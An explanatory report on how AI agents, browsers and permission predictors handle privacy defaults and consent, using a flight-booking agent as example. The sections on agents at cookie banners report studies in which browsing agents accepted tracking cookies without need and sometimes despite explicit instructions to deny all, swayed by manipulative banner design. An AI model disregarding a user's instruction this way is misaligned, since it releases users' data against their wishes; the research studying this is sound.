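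Microsoft replied that Windows 8 told users about the setting during installation, where they could accept the "express" settings or customize them. A newly configured agent raises the same question of whether clicking through an installation screen counts as a choice. In this dispute, however, it was the advertisers who insisted that leaving a default unchanged does not express a choice. Microsoft stopped turning the setting on by default in 2015, and the web's standards body closed the project in 2019.

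Global Privacy Control, a browser opt-out signal launched in 2020, was backed by California law. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. The signal can only express an opt-out. Morel and Fischer-Hübner note that it cannot serve as consent under the GDPR, since the absence of an opt-out does not count as agreement.

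The states still disagree about defaults:

- Colorado does not accept a signal that is on by default in a browser or operating system that came with the device. If a person installs a separate tool marketed for protecting privacy, however, the state's rules treat that decision as the choice to opt out.
- Connecticut's statute requires that the signal not use a default setting and that the consumer make an affirmative choice. It contains no express exception for privacy tools.
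- California's statute calls for signals free of defaults that presuppose what the consumer wants. But in 2020 the attorney general removed an explicit ban on pre-selected settings from the draft regulations, which left room for privacy browsers that send the signal from the start.

Colorado's rule is the most useful model for an agent. An agent that the traveler installed to opt out of data sales would probably satisfy it, but a general assistant that came with the traveler's phone and opts out by default probably would not. Companies therefore have less freedom to make refusal the default in these states than under the GDPR, which requires protective defaults.

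California's AB 566, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires browsers to offer an easy-to-find setting that sends an opt-out signal, but leaves it to users to turn the signal on. Chrome and Safari had no such setting built in when the law passed. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind browser makers.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, the 2025 proposal to make websites respect browser preferences, goes further because its signals could express consent as well as refusal. The proposed text would allow automated, machine-readable consent only if it meets the GDPR's existing conditions, so a browser-wide "accept everything" setting would remain legally doubtful even if the proposal became law. Member states have also moved to reject the proposal, which is another reason not to rely on it.

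### Tools that answer cookie banners

Cookie-banner tools show the asymmetry in practice. The browser extension "I don't care about cookies" removes banners and accepts cookies when it has to. The version of Firefox's banner handling that Morel and Fischer-Hübner first examined refused cookies where it could and otherwise accepted them, and they found no valid consent in the cases where it accepted. Firefox later offered a mode that only refuses. Consent-O-Matic is the best legal model of the three because, when it cannot refuse, it leaves the banner on the screen rather than accepting cookies to remove it.

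Refusing is also technically harder than accepting, which usually takes one click. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) describes how such software looks for a banner, collects the buttons and compares their labels with a list of words such as "reject," "decline" and "deny." If the banner is still there after a click, the software opens the settings panel and looks for a second button that confirms the refusal.

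Word lists can also reverse the user's answer. An earlier tool, BannerClick, searched for "accept" and clicked buttons labeled "NOT Accept" on 13 of 444 sites. This turned an intended acceptance into a refusal, but a tool that looks for refusals could make the opposite mistake and release data the user wanted to keep private. The newer software skips acceptance buttons containing words such as "only" or "without" and flags failed attempts for a person to check. A consumer tool also needs to flag failed attempts, so that the user can check them.

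### AI agents at the banner

A browsing agent has no word list to follow when a banner gets in the way of its task. In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl built a copy of an Austrian news site and asked three models to summarize the headline article. They tested each model ten times on each of three banners: a footer that the agent could ignore, a window that blocked the page, and a blocking window that also used crude pressure tactics, including a claim that 97.3 percent of users choose full activation.

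| Banner | GPT-4o accepted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted | Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blocking window | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blocking window with crude pressure | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Two of the models accepted the cookie banner in the footer every time, although they could have read the article without touching it. The button for denying all cookies was in a settings panel that no model opened, so the agents that did not accept left the banner unanswered rather than refusing. In California, leaving it unanswered would keep the user opted in.

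That test had only ten trials per cell and used old models. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) ran 24,120 trials with six somewhat newer models on mock websites where a banner blocked the page. When the agents had no instructions about privacy, they accepted in 84.5 percent of the trials in which they answered the banner. When told that they must deny all cookies, they still accepted in 14.4 percent. The banner's design made a large difference, as a selection of the nine designs shows.

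| Banner design | Acceptance without a privacy instruction | Acceptance despite an instruction to deny all |
|---|---|---|
| No decline button | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Pre-checked options | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative wording | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Neutral control | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Highlighted decline button | 61.8% | 1.0% |

Manipulative wording increased acceptance here, but it stopped every agent in the Austrian test. The most likely explanation is that Nitu and colleagues made their banner so obviously deceptive that it looked like a scam. Agents may detect crude manipulation but still be influenced by the milder kind that real websites use.

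The choice of model also mattered. When instructed to deny, Claude Sonnet 4 still accepted in 1.8 percent of trials and GPT-4o-mini in 46.7 percent. The same instruction can therefore be much less reliable in one product than in another. Saito and colleagues add that an agent's consent may be legally invalid and still start tracking, because advertising systems treat the signal as permission.

Commercial products vary just as much. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on a shoe shop's website, where a cookie banner offered "accept all" and "deny all" side by side. Four accepted in at least one of three settings, though refusing was just as easy. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Computer Use accepted only when they had to answer the banner to see the price. Claude for Chrome refused in that setting. One configuration of Browser Use accepted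 in all three settings because the product came with an extension, "I still don't care about cookies," that accepts automatically, without involving the language model.

Google's Project Mariner involved the user, but the study gives two accounts of how. According to the results table, Mariner notified the user that it would accept, while according to the text, it asked how to proceed. The consent can be valid only if Mariner waits for an answer, so a tester should record whether it notified the user or asked.

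In the most recent test, reported in *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, visit live websites and dismiss anything that obstructed the pages. Across 445 sites, the agent made 201 clicks that explicitly accepted cookies, 47 on vaguer buttons such as "OK," and one that refused. When the researchers could confirm that a site had registered the choice, code from an average of 9.2 new outside domains loaded within ten seconds, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page.

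This agent accepted cookies without being asked to, because it had been instructed to clear obstacles. A product team could easily put the same instruction in an agent's standing instructions without thinking of it as a privacy decision. Sakib and colleagues studied only one model, so their counts are weak evidence about stronger agents. They also ran the study from the United States, where banners are rarer than in the EU. All four tests used models well behind the best of late 2026.

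Sakib and colleagues recommend making consent an explicit setting that the user controls. This remedy does not depend on the model. For the flight agent, ordinary browser code could send the opt-out signal and click "reject" before the language model sees the page, and the model would be unable to click "accept." If the code finds no way to refuse, the agent can look for another site or show the banner to the traveler.

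## Predicting the user's choice and deciding when to ask

Browser code can refuse advertising cookies for every traveler, but no fixed rule can determine whether a particular traveler wants a particular airline to have their passport number. To decide without asking, the agent has to predict the traveler's choice. Researchers have tried sorting people into groups, training a classifier on earlier decisions, and giving a language model the person's history or a written description of their wishes.

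### Sorting users into profiles

The profile method needs very little from a new user. In *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, the draft of a study on Android phones, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) gave 84 people an app for managing permissions. Every day for a week, they also sent each person a notice of how often apps had used data such as location. The notices often gave the reason too. They then used the participants' final settings to build an assistant.

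1. They calculated how often each person allowed or denied access for each combination of app category, permission and purpose, such as games that use location for advertising. A clustering algorithm then grouped people with similar patterns into seven profiles.
2. A newcomer answers at most five yes-or-no questions. A decision tree picks the questions that best separate the profiles, and leaves out any that do not apply to the apps on that person's phone.
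3. A classifier combines the newcomer's profile with the app category, permission and purpose, and recommends which permissions to deny.

Giving the classifier the profile raised its F-1 score, a single measure of false alarms and missed cases, from 74 to 90 percent. In the finished study, *Follow My Recommendations* (2016), users adopted 78.7 percent of the recommendations.

One permissive profile held 67 of the 84 people, the strictest held two, and the other five held 15 in total. A newcomer with unusual preferences therefore got advice based on about three other people. The participants were also far from typical, since 78 were men and all had modified their phones to gain full control over the software. In addition, a profile gives the same answer for an app every time, while people's answers often depend on the occasion.

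### Learning from past decisions and their context

In 2017, Wijesekera and colleagues designed a classifier whose most useful inputs were how often the user had denied similar requests, whether the requesting app was visible, and which other app was on the screen. The requesting app's name did not help.

The researchers compared the classifier with ask-on-first-use, the standard method on phones, which asks once for each combination of app and permission and then reuses the answer. When they used each participant's first answer to predict that person's later answers, the prediction was wrong 15.4 percent of the time. A classifier trained on a random selection of answers had an error rate of 7.8 percent. The best version was trained on other people's answers plus the user's own answers to 12 first-use prompts, and its error rate was 3.2 percent.

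Participants in the 2017 study knew that a denial would not affect the app, so refusing had no consequences for them. The 2018 study, *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, removed this weakness by running the classifier on people's phones, where it actually withheld data. The error rates for both studies come from slides by Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues for *Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection*.

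| Study | Errors, ask-on-first-use | Errors, classifier | Prompts per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, replayed answers | 15.4% | 3.2% | 12 for both |
| 2018, live phones | 20.0% | 5.3% | 15 for ask-on-first-use, 12 for the classifier |

Both methods were somewhat less accurate when choices had real consequences, but the gap between them stayed about the same. Wijesekera and colleagues add in their written summary that participants did not notice crashes or lost functions, partly because the phone sometimes gave apps fake data instead of refusing outright. An agent can rarely do the same, because an airline, for example, will not accept an invented passport number.

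According to the slides, the classifier's F-score was 0.83 for requests that users allowed but only 0.50 for those they denied, barely better than the 0.45 of ask-on-first-use. A classifier with a low overall error rate can therefore still perform poorly on requests that users would deny, where a mistake releases data.

The average error rate also combines two groups of users with very different results. Just over half the participants in the 2017 study allowed or denied nearly everything, and Wijesekera and colleagues call them "Defaulters". The rest, the "Contextuals", varied their answers with the circumstances. Ask-on-first-use was right 93 percent of the time for Defaulters and 64 percent for Contextuals. When the classifier had to rely on other people's answers to predict a new user's choices, it was right 86 percent of the time for Defaulters and 56 percent for Contextuals, which is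 close to chance.

For ten of the 131 participants, the classifier still had low confidence in some decisions after 12 prompts. All ten were Contextuals, and its median accuracy for them was 60 percent, compared with 98 percent for everyone else. Asking them about every doubtful request would have meant about 42 prompts an hour, so Wijesekera and colleagues suggest limiting the prompts for such users and accepting more errors. The people with the most particular wishes would then get the worst predictions and have little chance to correct them. An agent that books a flight makes far fewer requests, so it can ask these users more often without overwhelming them.

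### Giving a language model the user's past decisions

Agents keep needing kinds of data that no classifier has been trained on, so Wu and colleagues used a language model, which can compare a new request with earlier ones without retraining.

The study recruited 205 people in the United States and kept 203 after removing two invalid responses. Participants trained a futuristic personal assistant in vignettes, or short invented scenarios. They first chose the tools and data the assistant would need for several tasks, then answered 20 permission questions in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each item of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time but be asked next time, withhold it this time but be asked next time, or never share it. Five of the 20 questions included data that the task did not need, and every question included a warning that this could happen.

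Over-permissioning was common despite the warning. Only 3 percent of participants never did it, and 90 percent did it on at least 15.4 percent of the requests they saw. Misunderstanding the task explains part of this, since participants who wrongly believed an item was necessary shared it 78 percent of the time. But participants also shared 38 percent of the items they had correctly judged unnecessary. They often made the opposite mistake with sensitive data, withholding passport information 54 percent of the time when the task required it.

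To predict a person's choice, OpenAI's o3-mini model receives their age range, education, gender, attitudes to AI and privacy, and past decisions. It also receives suggestions from collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choice from the choices of people with similar records. Wu and colleagues pass on only the most reliable of these suggestions, which cover 35 percent of requests. The model then outputs "share" or "withhold", along with a confidence level.

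The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, always on questions it had not seen. It was right 85.1 percent of the time. Participants had allowed 5,244 of these requests, so a program that shared everything would have been right 69.3 percent of the time.

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy | Share of the user's refusals that it would override |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, always shares | 69.3% | 100% |
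| Personal details, no past decisions | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| Past decisions from 1 to 4 tasks | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| Past decisions from 4 to 16 tasks | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Without a history of the user's decisions, the predictor was less accurate than blind sharing, although it released far less data against people's wishes. Decisions from just a few tasks helped a lot. Even with the full history, it would have overridden about one refusal in seven.

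Wu and colleagues also report 94.4 percent accuracy for high-confidence predictions. According to their results section, the predictor decides 25.9 percent of requests at a confidence threshold of 0.91 and leaves 74.1 percent undecided. If a flight booking needs a dozen items of data, such an agent would decide about three and ask the traveler about the other nine. The introduction says that the stricter threshold means compromising "on making predictions for 74.1% of the data", which could be misread as the share that the system decides.

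The test also excluded every answer in which a participant wanted the assistant to ask next time. On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8 percent of items and "never share" for 10.7 percent, so the excluded answers were more than half of the total. The 85.1 percent figure therefore covers only items for which participants gave a permanent answer.

The predictor was least accurate for some of the data that matter most in a booking. It was right about payment details only 59.1 percent of the time, while it was always right about fitness goals. It would have withheld 87.5 percent of the payment details that participants were willing to share, so an agent that followed it would often be unable to pay for the flight it found.

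Newer models may not make up for a lack of data on a user's past decisions. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySIM*, asked nine models to predict the answers of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including that of Wu and colleagues. They gave the models each person's demographics, experience with technology and stated attitudes to privacy, but none of their past decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4 percent of the time. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this figure is not comparable with accuracy on yes-or-no decisions. Larger models and longer reasoning hardly helped, and stated attitudes were often not the best predictor of what people chose.

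### Giving a language model a written statement

A user could also tell the agent what they want. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected privacy statements from 307 people in Britain and the United States. Participants typically spent about eight minutes answering four broad questions, such as how they weigh privacy against convenience. They then made 14,682 decisions about whether popular phone apps could use the camera, contacts, location and other resources.

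The researchers first tested six language models without the statements. GPT-4.1 did best, matching the majority's choice on 86 percent of the tasks. The models agreed with individuals much less often, and Mistral Medium 3 matched one participant on only 27 percent of that person's decisions. A model can match the majority and still disagree with many individuals. If 60 out of 100 people refuse a request and the model also refuses, it disagrees with the other 40.

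Adding the statements raised GPT-4o's agreement with individual decisions only from 66.5 to 70.4 percent, while a program that refused everything would have reached about 56 percent. The effect varied widely, with agreement rising by up to 55 percentage points for some people and falling by up to 33 for others. It rose most for people who had firm views and acted on them. People who described themselves as permissive but refused a lot, or the reverse, were among those for whom it fell most.

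Past decisions did not reliably help here either. When Groschupp and colleagues added eight of a person's decisions to the statement, agreement fell by about one point. The model wrongly granted fewer requests but wrongly refused more. Wu and colleagues saw a much larger benefit from history, but they usually supplied more of it, added suggestions from similar users, and tested only settled preferences. Designers should therefore test whether history helps with the decisions their product will handle.

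Neither study tested its predictor on tool requests worded to mislead it. Groschupp and colleagues assume that apps do not make such requests. Wu and colleagues would run the predictor outside the language model that carries out the task, which should make it harder to manipulate, but the predictor still has to read the tool's request.

### Whether the model's reasons persuaded people

Groschupp and colleagues also showed participants some of GPT-4o's personalized decisions, along with the model's reasons for each. In 611 cases, either the participant or the model had allowed access and the other had refused it. After seeing the reasons, participants agreed with the model in 49 percent of these cases, kept their own view in 42 percent and were unsure in the rest.

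The model may have accounted for something the participants had missed, or its explanation may simply have been persuasive. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which, because all participants read the reasons along with the decision. Participants also answered a single question about both, so anyone who liked the explanation could not reject the decision separately.

Participants who had allowed access accepted the model's decision to refuse it in 60 percent of cases, but those who had refused access accepted its decision to allow it in only 27 percent. The two figures would probably be closer if people had merely deferred to the model. Many participants may have realized, for example, that an app did not need their contacts for the task. But people may also find it easier to endorse the cautious answer when researchers are asking them about privacy.

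A better experiment would show some participants the decision alone and others a reason for the opposite decision. Without such a comparison, the 49 percent is evidence that people accept the model's choices, but only weak evidence that those choices were right. Participants reversed more than a quarter of the disputed refusals after reading an argument for sharing. If an agent takes its argument from a booking tool's stated reason for requesting a passport number, that argument may persuade the traveler to release the number.

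### The rule for asking

The agent should ask the user, rather than act on its prediction, when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm from that error exceeds the burden of interrupting them.

Suppose that interrupting the traveler does 1 unit of harm. Sending the passport number against the traveler's wishes does 50 units, because nobody can take it back. Withholding it when the traveler would have agreed does 4, because the traveler can still release it after a delay. These values are invented to illustrate the rule.

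| Estimated chance that the traveler would agree | Expected cost of sending | Expected cost of withholding | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5 | 3.96 | 1 | Send |
| 90% | 5 | 3.6 | 1 | Ask |
| 20% | 40 | 0.8 | 1 | Withhold |

With these values, the agent may send the number without asking only if it is at least 98 percent sure that the traveler would agree, since a 2 percent chance of a 50-unit loss equals the loss from asking. It may withhold the number without asking if it is at least 75 percent sure that the traveler would refuse. The threshold for sending is higher because a wrongful disclosure does much more harm than a wrongful refusal.

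The gap between the thresholds depends on the situation, so using a single confidence threshold for all data is a mistake. If the fare expires in five minutes, a wrongful refusal may do 20 units of harm rather than 4, so the agent has to be 95 percent sure before it withholds the number without asking. For a seat preference, a wrongful disclosure might do only 2 units of harm, so the agent could share it without asking when it is just over 50 percent sure.

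Groschupp and colleagues tried separate thresholds on their data, requiring 100 percent confidence for a grant and only 50 percent for a refusal. The system then decided 64.3 percent of requests and made no wrongful grants, although 30 percent of its decisions were wrongful refusals. The study's other figures imply that GPT-4o's output was a refusal for about 65 percent of all requests, almost exactly the share that the system decided, so the system must have granted practically nothing without asking the user. Refusing automatically and asking before sharing may well be a good design, but the absence of wrongful grants does not show that the model can recognize safe grants.

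The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the chance of error. Groschupp and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its answer. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more participants agreed with it, but GPT-4.1 was highly confident almost regardless of how many agreed. GPT-5 did not provide these probabilities. Wu and colleagues instead used the model's self-reported confidence.

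With either measure, a tester should collect the decisions to which the system assigns 99 percent confidence and count how many were right. If only 90 percent were right, sending the passport number has an expected loss of 5 units rather than 0.5, and the agent should have asked the user. The tester should run this check separately for sensitive data, where Wu and colleagues found some of the lowest accuracy.

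The simple rule assumes that the user's answer will be right. If users sometimes approve things they would reject on reflection, the expected harm from those mistakes counts against asking, along with the interruption. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond their original requests. Participants who could set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They let 148 excessive actions through, 133 of them by approving a prompt. When answers are this unreliable, an extra prompt may do little good, and a firm limit on what the agent can send may help more.

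The timing of a confirmation request also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a study that treated confirmation as a scheduling problem, in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. When a task involves sharing data, the first checkpoint has to come before any data is shared.

Users of commercial agents have had little influence over any of this. Michael and Roesner found that the only alternative these products tended to offer to constant confirmation requests was AI guardrails, in which a model judges whether an action may go ahead. Users could not always control these guardrails.

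### What counts as a correct decision

Accuracy measures agreement with a standard, so it can change greatly depending on the standard chosen. Groschupp and colleagues included six tasks in which the app clearly needed the permission, such as camera access for taking a picture, and six in which it clearly did not. The table shows how the same personalized decisions by GPT-4o score against three standards.

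| Standard for a correct decision | Access clearly needed | Access clearly unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| The user's first choice | 91% | 55% |
| The user's first choice, or the model's when users came to prefer it | 95% | 79% |
| The researchers' judgment of what the task required | 99% | 87% |

Where access was clearly unnecessary, the model looks barely better than chance by one standard but quite good by another. The middle row is an estimate that assumes users would have reacted to all the decisions as they did to those they reviewed. It also includes users who may have agreed only because the model's reasons persuaded them.

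None of the three standards is enough alone. Following the user's first choice respects their authority over their own data, but first choices include hasty clicks and misunderstandings. A choice made after reflection is better evidence of what the user wants, provided that the explanation they received was fair. The task's requirements are easier to check, but they leave out legitimate differences between people. For example, a traveler may prefer to lose a booking rather than give a passport number to a small booking service that needs it.

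If users share too much, a system that learns from their choices will do the same, and it will still score as accurate because it is measured against those choices. In the study by Wu and colleagues, for instance, participants gave out a workspace name in 89 percent of the cases where the task did not need it. A predictor that copied them would repeat that mistake thousands of times. Even with Wijesekera and colleagues' best error rate of 3.2 percent, a phone that receives a request every 15 seconds would make about 180 wrong decisions a day if that rate held for every request.

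A partial remedy is for the agent to check whether the booking requires an item before predicting whether the traveler would share it. If the item isn't required, the agent withholds it without consulting the traveler's record. The agent then predicts preferences only for necessary items, where people reasonably differ. This check can also fail. Some models in Groschupp and colleagues' study granted unnecessary access because the request sounded plausible, such as a booking app's request for the user's location.

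An evaluation should report agreement with users and over-sharing separately, and split each figure by type of data. It should also report results for the worst-served users. Wu and colleagues' predictor was right about every decision for 12.7 percent of users, but its accuracy averaged only 69.7 percent for the fifth of users it predicted worst.

### When the system learns from its own decisions

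A predictor in daily use produces records it could learn from, and some of them are misleading. Suppose the agent wrongly predicts that the traveler is willing to give hotels a phone number and sends it, and the traveler does not notice. If the log records this only as an allowed request, the next round of training treats it as the traveler's own choice. The predictor becomes more confident, so the agent asks less often and sends the number to more hotels. With collaborative filtering, the error can also affect other people whose records look similar.

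The log should therefore record who made each decision, and the system should train only on the user's own answers. But a system that asks only when it is unsure cannot detect when a confident prediction is wrong. Wijesekera and colleagues avoided this in their 2017 study by asking about a randomly selected request each day, regardless of what a classifier might have predicted. An agent can similarly ask the user before making a small, random share of the disclosures it has high confidence in. The number has to stay small because the researchers warn that repeated prompts lead to habituation and make the answers less reliable as training data.

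The log should also record the circumstances of each answer, including the recipient and the purpose. Yan describes Janus, a permission assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

These records are themselves sensitive because they show what a person prefers to hide and from whom. Freiberger proposes storing the profile on the user's device and keeping general patterns instead of a detailed history. Keeping only patterns protects the user if someone gains access to the profile, but it makes wrong predictions harder to trace and correct. Storing the profile on the device also rules out the usual form of collaborative filtering, which needs many people's decisions in one place. A workable compromise is to keep detailed records on the device only long enough for the traveler to review them,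 and to let the traveler choose whether to share any to improve predictions for others.

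## Setting the default: opt-in, opt-out and who has to act

Many people never change a product's default settings, so the designer of the flight agent has to decide what happens when a traveler installs it and changes nothing. Two defaults are easy to confuse here. When the user does nothing, one determines whether data flow and the other whether software decides. They can be combined in four ways.

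| | Data stay put if the user does nothing | Data flow if the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **No software decides for the user** | A phone app gets no location until the user taps "allow" | A chatbot company trains its models on conversations until the user turns this off |
| **Software decides without being turned on** | A privacy browser sends an opt-out signal from the first launch | A browsing agent comes with an extension that accepts cookies |

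Automation that is on by default can therefore protect privacy, as long as it refuses by default. A Californian who installs the privacy browser and never opens its settings still opts out of data sales, perhaps without knowing the right exists. The extension that Ukani and colleagues found in one configuration of Browser Use is also on by default, but it gives data away.

The label "opt-out-only" fits three of the four combinations. In each, either data flows or the system decides until the user objects, so the label is a poor indicator of how much data a product releases. Turning automation off can even reduce privacy. If the Californian disables the browser's signal, websites return to their own default, which is often to sell the data.

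A predictive assistant shares some data and withholds other data, so it is neither strictly opt-in nor strictly opt-out. Its default depends on what it does when it knows little about the user. A tester can check this by setting up a new account, leaving the settings unchanged, and seeing whether the assistant shares a passport number when a booking site requests one.

### Why people keep the default

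Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three reasons why defaults stick, which can operate together.

Changing a default can take a lot of effort, even though keeping it takes none. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement. An agent creates a similar but smaller obstacle if the data-sharing switch is several menus deep.

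People also treat a default as advice. A traveler who finds "share passport details with travel sites" already on may assume the company has good reason to think this is safe. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever set them. A privacy assistant is presented as an adviser, so its defaults may be especially influential.

Finally, people judge alternatives against the default, and they tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the agent remembers card numbers by default, turning this off feels like losing a convenience, whereas if it doesn't, turning it on feels like giving up some privacy.

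Making the switch easier to find reduces only the effort of changing the default. A user who takes the default as a recommendation may keep it even when the switch is on the first screen.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out designs, covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

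The results varied widely. Defaults had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 comparisons, had no significant effect in ten, and significantly reduced uptake in two. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices.

To explain the variation, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's default relied on effort, endorsement and the status quo. Defaults that relied more on endorsement or the status quo had larger effects, while effort made no measurable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against concluding that effort is unimportant, because none of the experiments required as much effort as Chile's notarized statement.

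The average may be too high if researchers tend not to publish studies that find no effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They caution that such checks are less reliable when results vary this much.

Later work on nudges, a broader group of design changes that steer people's choices without removing any options, is less reassuring. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed more than 200 publications and found that the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04 standard deviations after adjusting for publication bias. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether any average effect remained. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*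 (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered a still broader range of interventions and found a corrected average of 0.063.

Neither correction is specific to defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives a separate figure for defaults, 0.58, but it is based on 14 observations and has a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00.

The corrections are also disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 percent of the effects in the collection were positive. The correction by Maier and colleagues assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. If most nudges instead have small positive effects and a few have large ones, the data can be explained without those missing results. Even under their model, the effects that are truly positive average 0.26.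 Data Colada, a blog about research methods, considers both the original and the corrected averages meaningless because the studies differ so much from one another.

The 27-point average effect from Jachimowicz and colleagues shows that a default can matter a great deal, but Replication Index and Data Colada are right that no average can predict what one switch in one product will do. Experiments on privacy choices are more relevant, although their results also conflict.

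### Experiments with permission to contact people

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 members of an online panel for permission to contact them about more health surveys. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, 48.2 percent agreed, but 96.3 percent ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to avoid contact.

The two versions differed in wording as well as in their default. To separate the effects of wording and default, a second experiment gave each of 235 people one of six versions with "yes" and "no" buttons. Two of these versions used a forced choice, in which neither button was selected in advance and people had to choose one to finish the questionnaire.

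| Wording | "No contact" preselected | Forced choice | "Contact" preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me about more health surveys" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |

With either wording, changing the default changed the choice of about 30 percent of people. Those with more education or internet experience were no less susceptible. The forced choice gave nearly the same result as the opt-out version, probably because members of a survey panel tend not to mind more surveys. Johnson and colleagues warn that the pattern could differ for other people and for more sensitive requests.

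Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the second experiment with 1,920 people and found no overall default effect. Under opt-out, 60.5 percent agreed to be contacted, compared with 61.1 percent under opt-in. The wording had a very large effect, with 91.7 percent agreeing when it was positive and 28.9 percent when it was negative.

Many participants may have missed the word "not." With the negative wording of the survey question, 71 percent chose "yes," which counted as refusing contact. In a similar test that offered information about organ donation, the effect of the wording reversed, and 24.9 percent accepted under the positive wording compared with 64.6 percent under the negative one. Most people chose "yes" to both versions of the survey question and "no" to both versions of the organ donation question. They seem to have reacted to the topic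 regardless of whether the wording was positive or negative. If so, a switch labeled "Do not share my passport number" will record the opposite of what some users want, whatever its default.

Chandrashekar and colleagues found a default effect when they asked people to imagine registering as organ donors in a new state, but it was much smaller than in the original 2003 study. The original figures below come from *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021). White adds that recent research generally finds smaller and less consistent default effects.

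| Agreed to be a donor | Opt-in | Forced choice | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 42% | 79% | 82% |
| Replication | 62.5% | 69.7% | 73.5% |

### An experiment with real cookie notices

Survey panels answer questions about contact and organ donation under artificial conditions. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) instead tested cookie notices on ordinary visitors to a German e-commerce website. In the experiment on defaults, the site showed each of more than 36,000 visitors one of nine notices, in rotation. Some notices listed purposes or companies, with a checkbox for each.

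About 30 percent of mobile visitors and 10 percent of desktop visitors accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked. Fewer than 0.1 percent did so when the boxes were empty, although 1 to 4 percent allowed at least one item.

These percentages include everyone who saw the notice, even the many people who ignored it. The difference is even larger among visitors who either accepted or declined everything on a notice that listed purposes. When the boxes were already ticked, 83.6 percent of these 1,380 visitors accepted everything. When the boxes were empty, 0.2 percent of 1,239 did. Ticking the boxes in advance barely changed how many people answered but almost completely reversed their answers, so most of those who answered apparently submitted the form as they found it.

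A pre-ticked box is an unusual default because it influences even people who act. A semi-automated system can have the same effect. If the agent asks the traveler to confirm and "share" is already selected, the traveler's click is an affirmative act but poor evidence that they decided to share.

Utz and colleagues compared their results with three million log entries from Cookiebot, a supplier of consent notices, covering 2,000 websites. Acceptance on these sites was 98.8 percent with ticked boxes and 5.6 percent with empty ones. The websites chose their own designs, so some of the gap may reflect different audiences. The German experiment does not have this problem, but it covers only one site, where about 85 percent of visitors stayed for less than ten seconds. People might take more care over an agent they use every day.

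A notice without pre-ticked boxes can still steer visitors toward accepting. Highlighting the button on a notice that offered only "accept" raised acceptance among mobile visitors from 39.2 to 50.8 percent.

### What AI companies do with conversations

When a traveler types a passport number into a chatbot, the company may also use the conversation to train its models by default. In the Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 documents from six American companies. The study covers policies from May 2025 and a change that Anthropic made that September. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' conversations by default.

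| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default | Clear way to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not stated in its policies, but suggested by a notice in the chatbot | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues are unclear about Google. Their summary table lists an opt-out, but they write elsewhere that the company gives no clear way to opt out. Companies often revise these policies, and several did so during the study, so anyone choosing a service should check its current terms.

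The default can also affect how long a company keeps the data. Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days if the user had opted out of training, and for five years otherwise. Opting out late may not help with earlier conversations, since a model already trained on them may remain in use.

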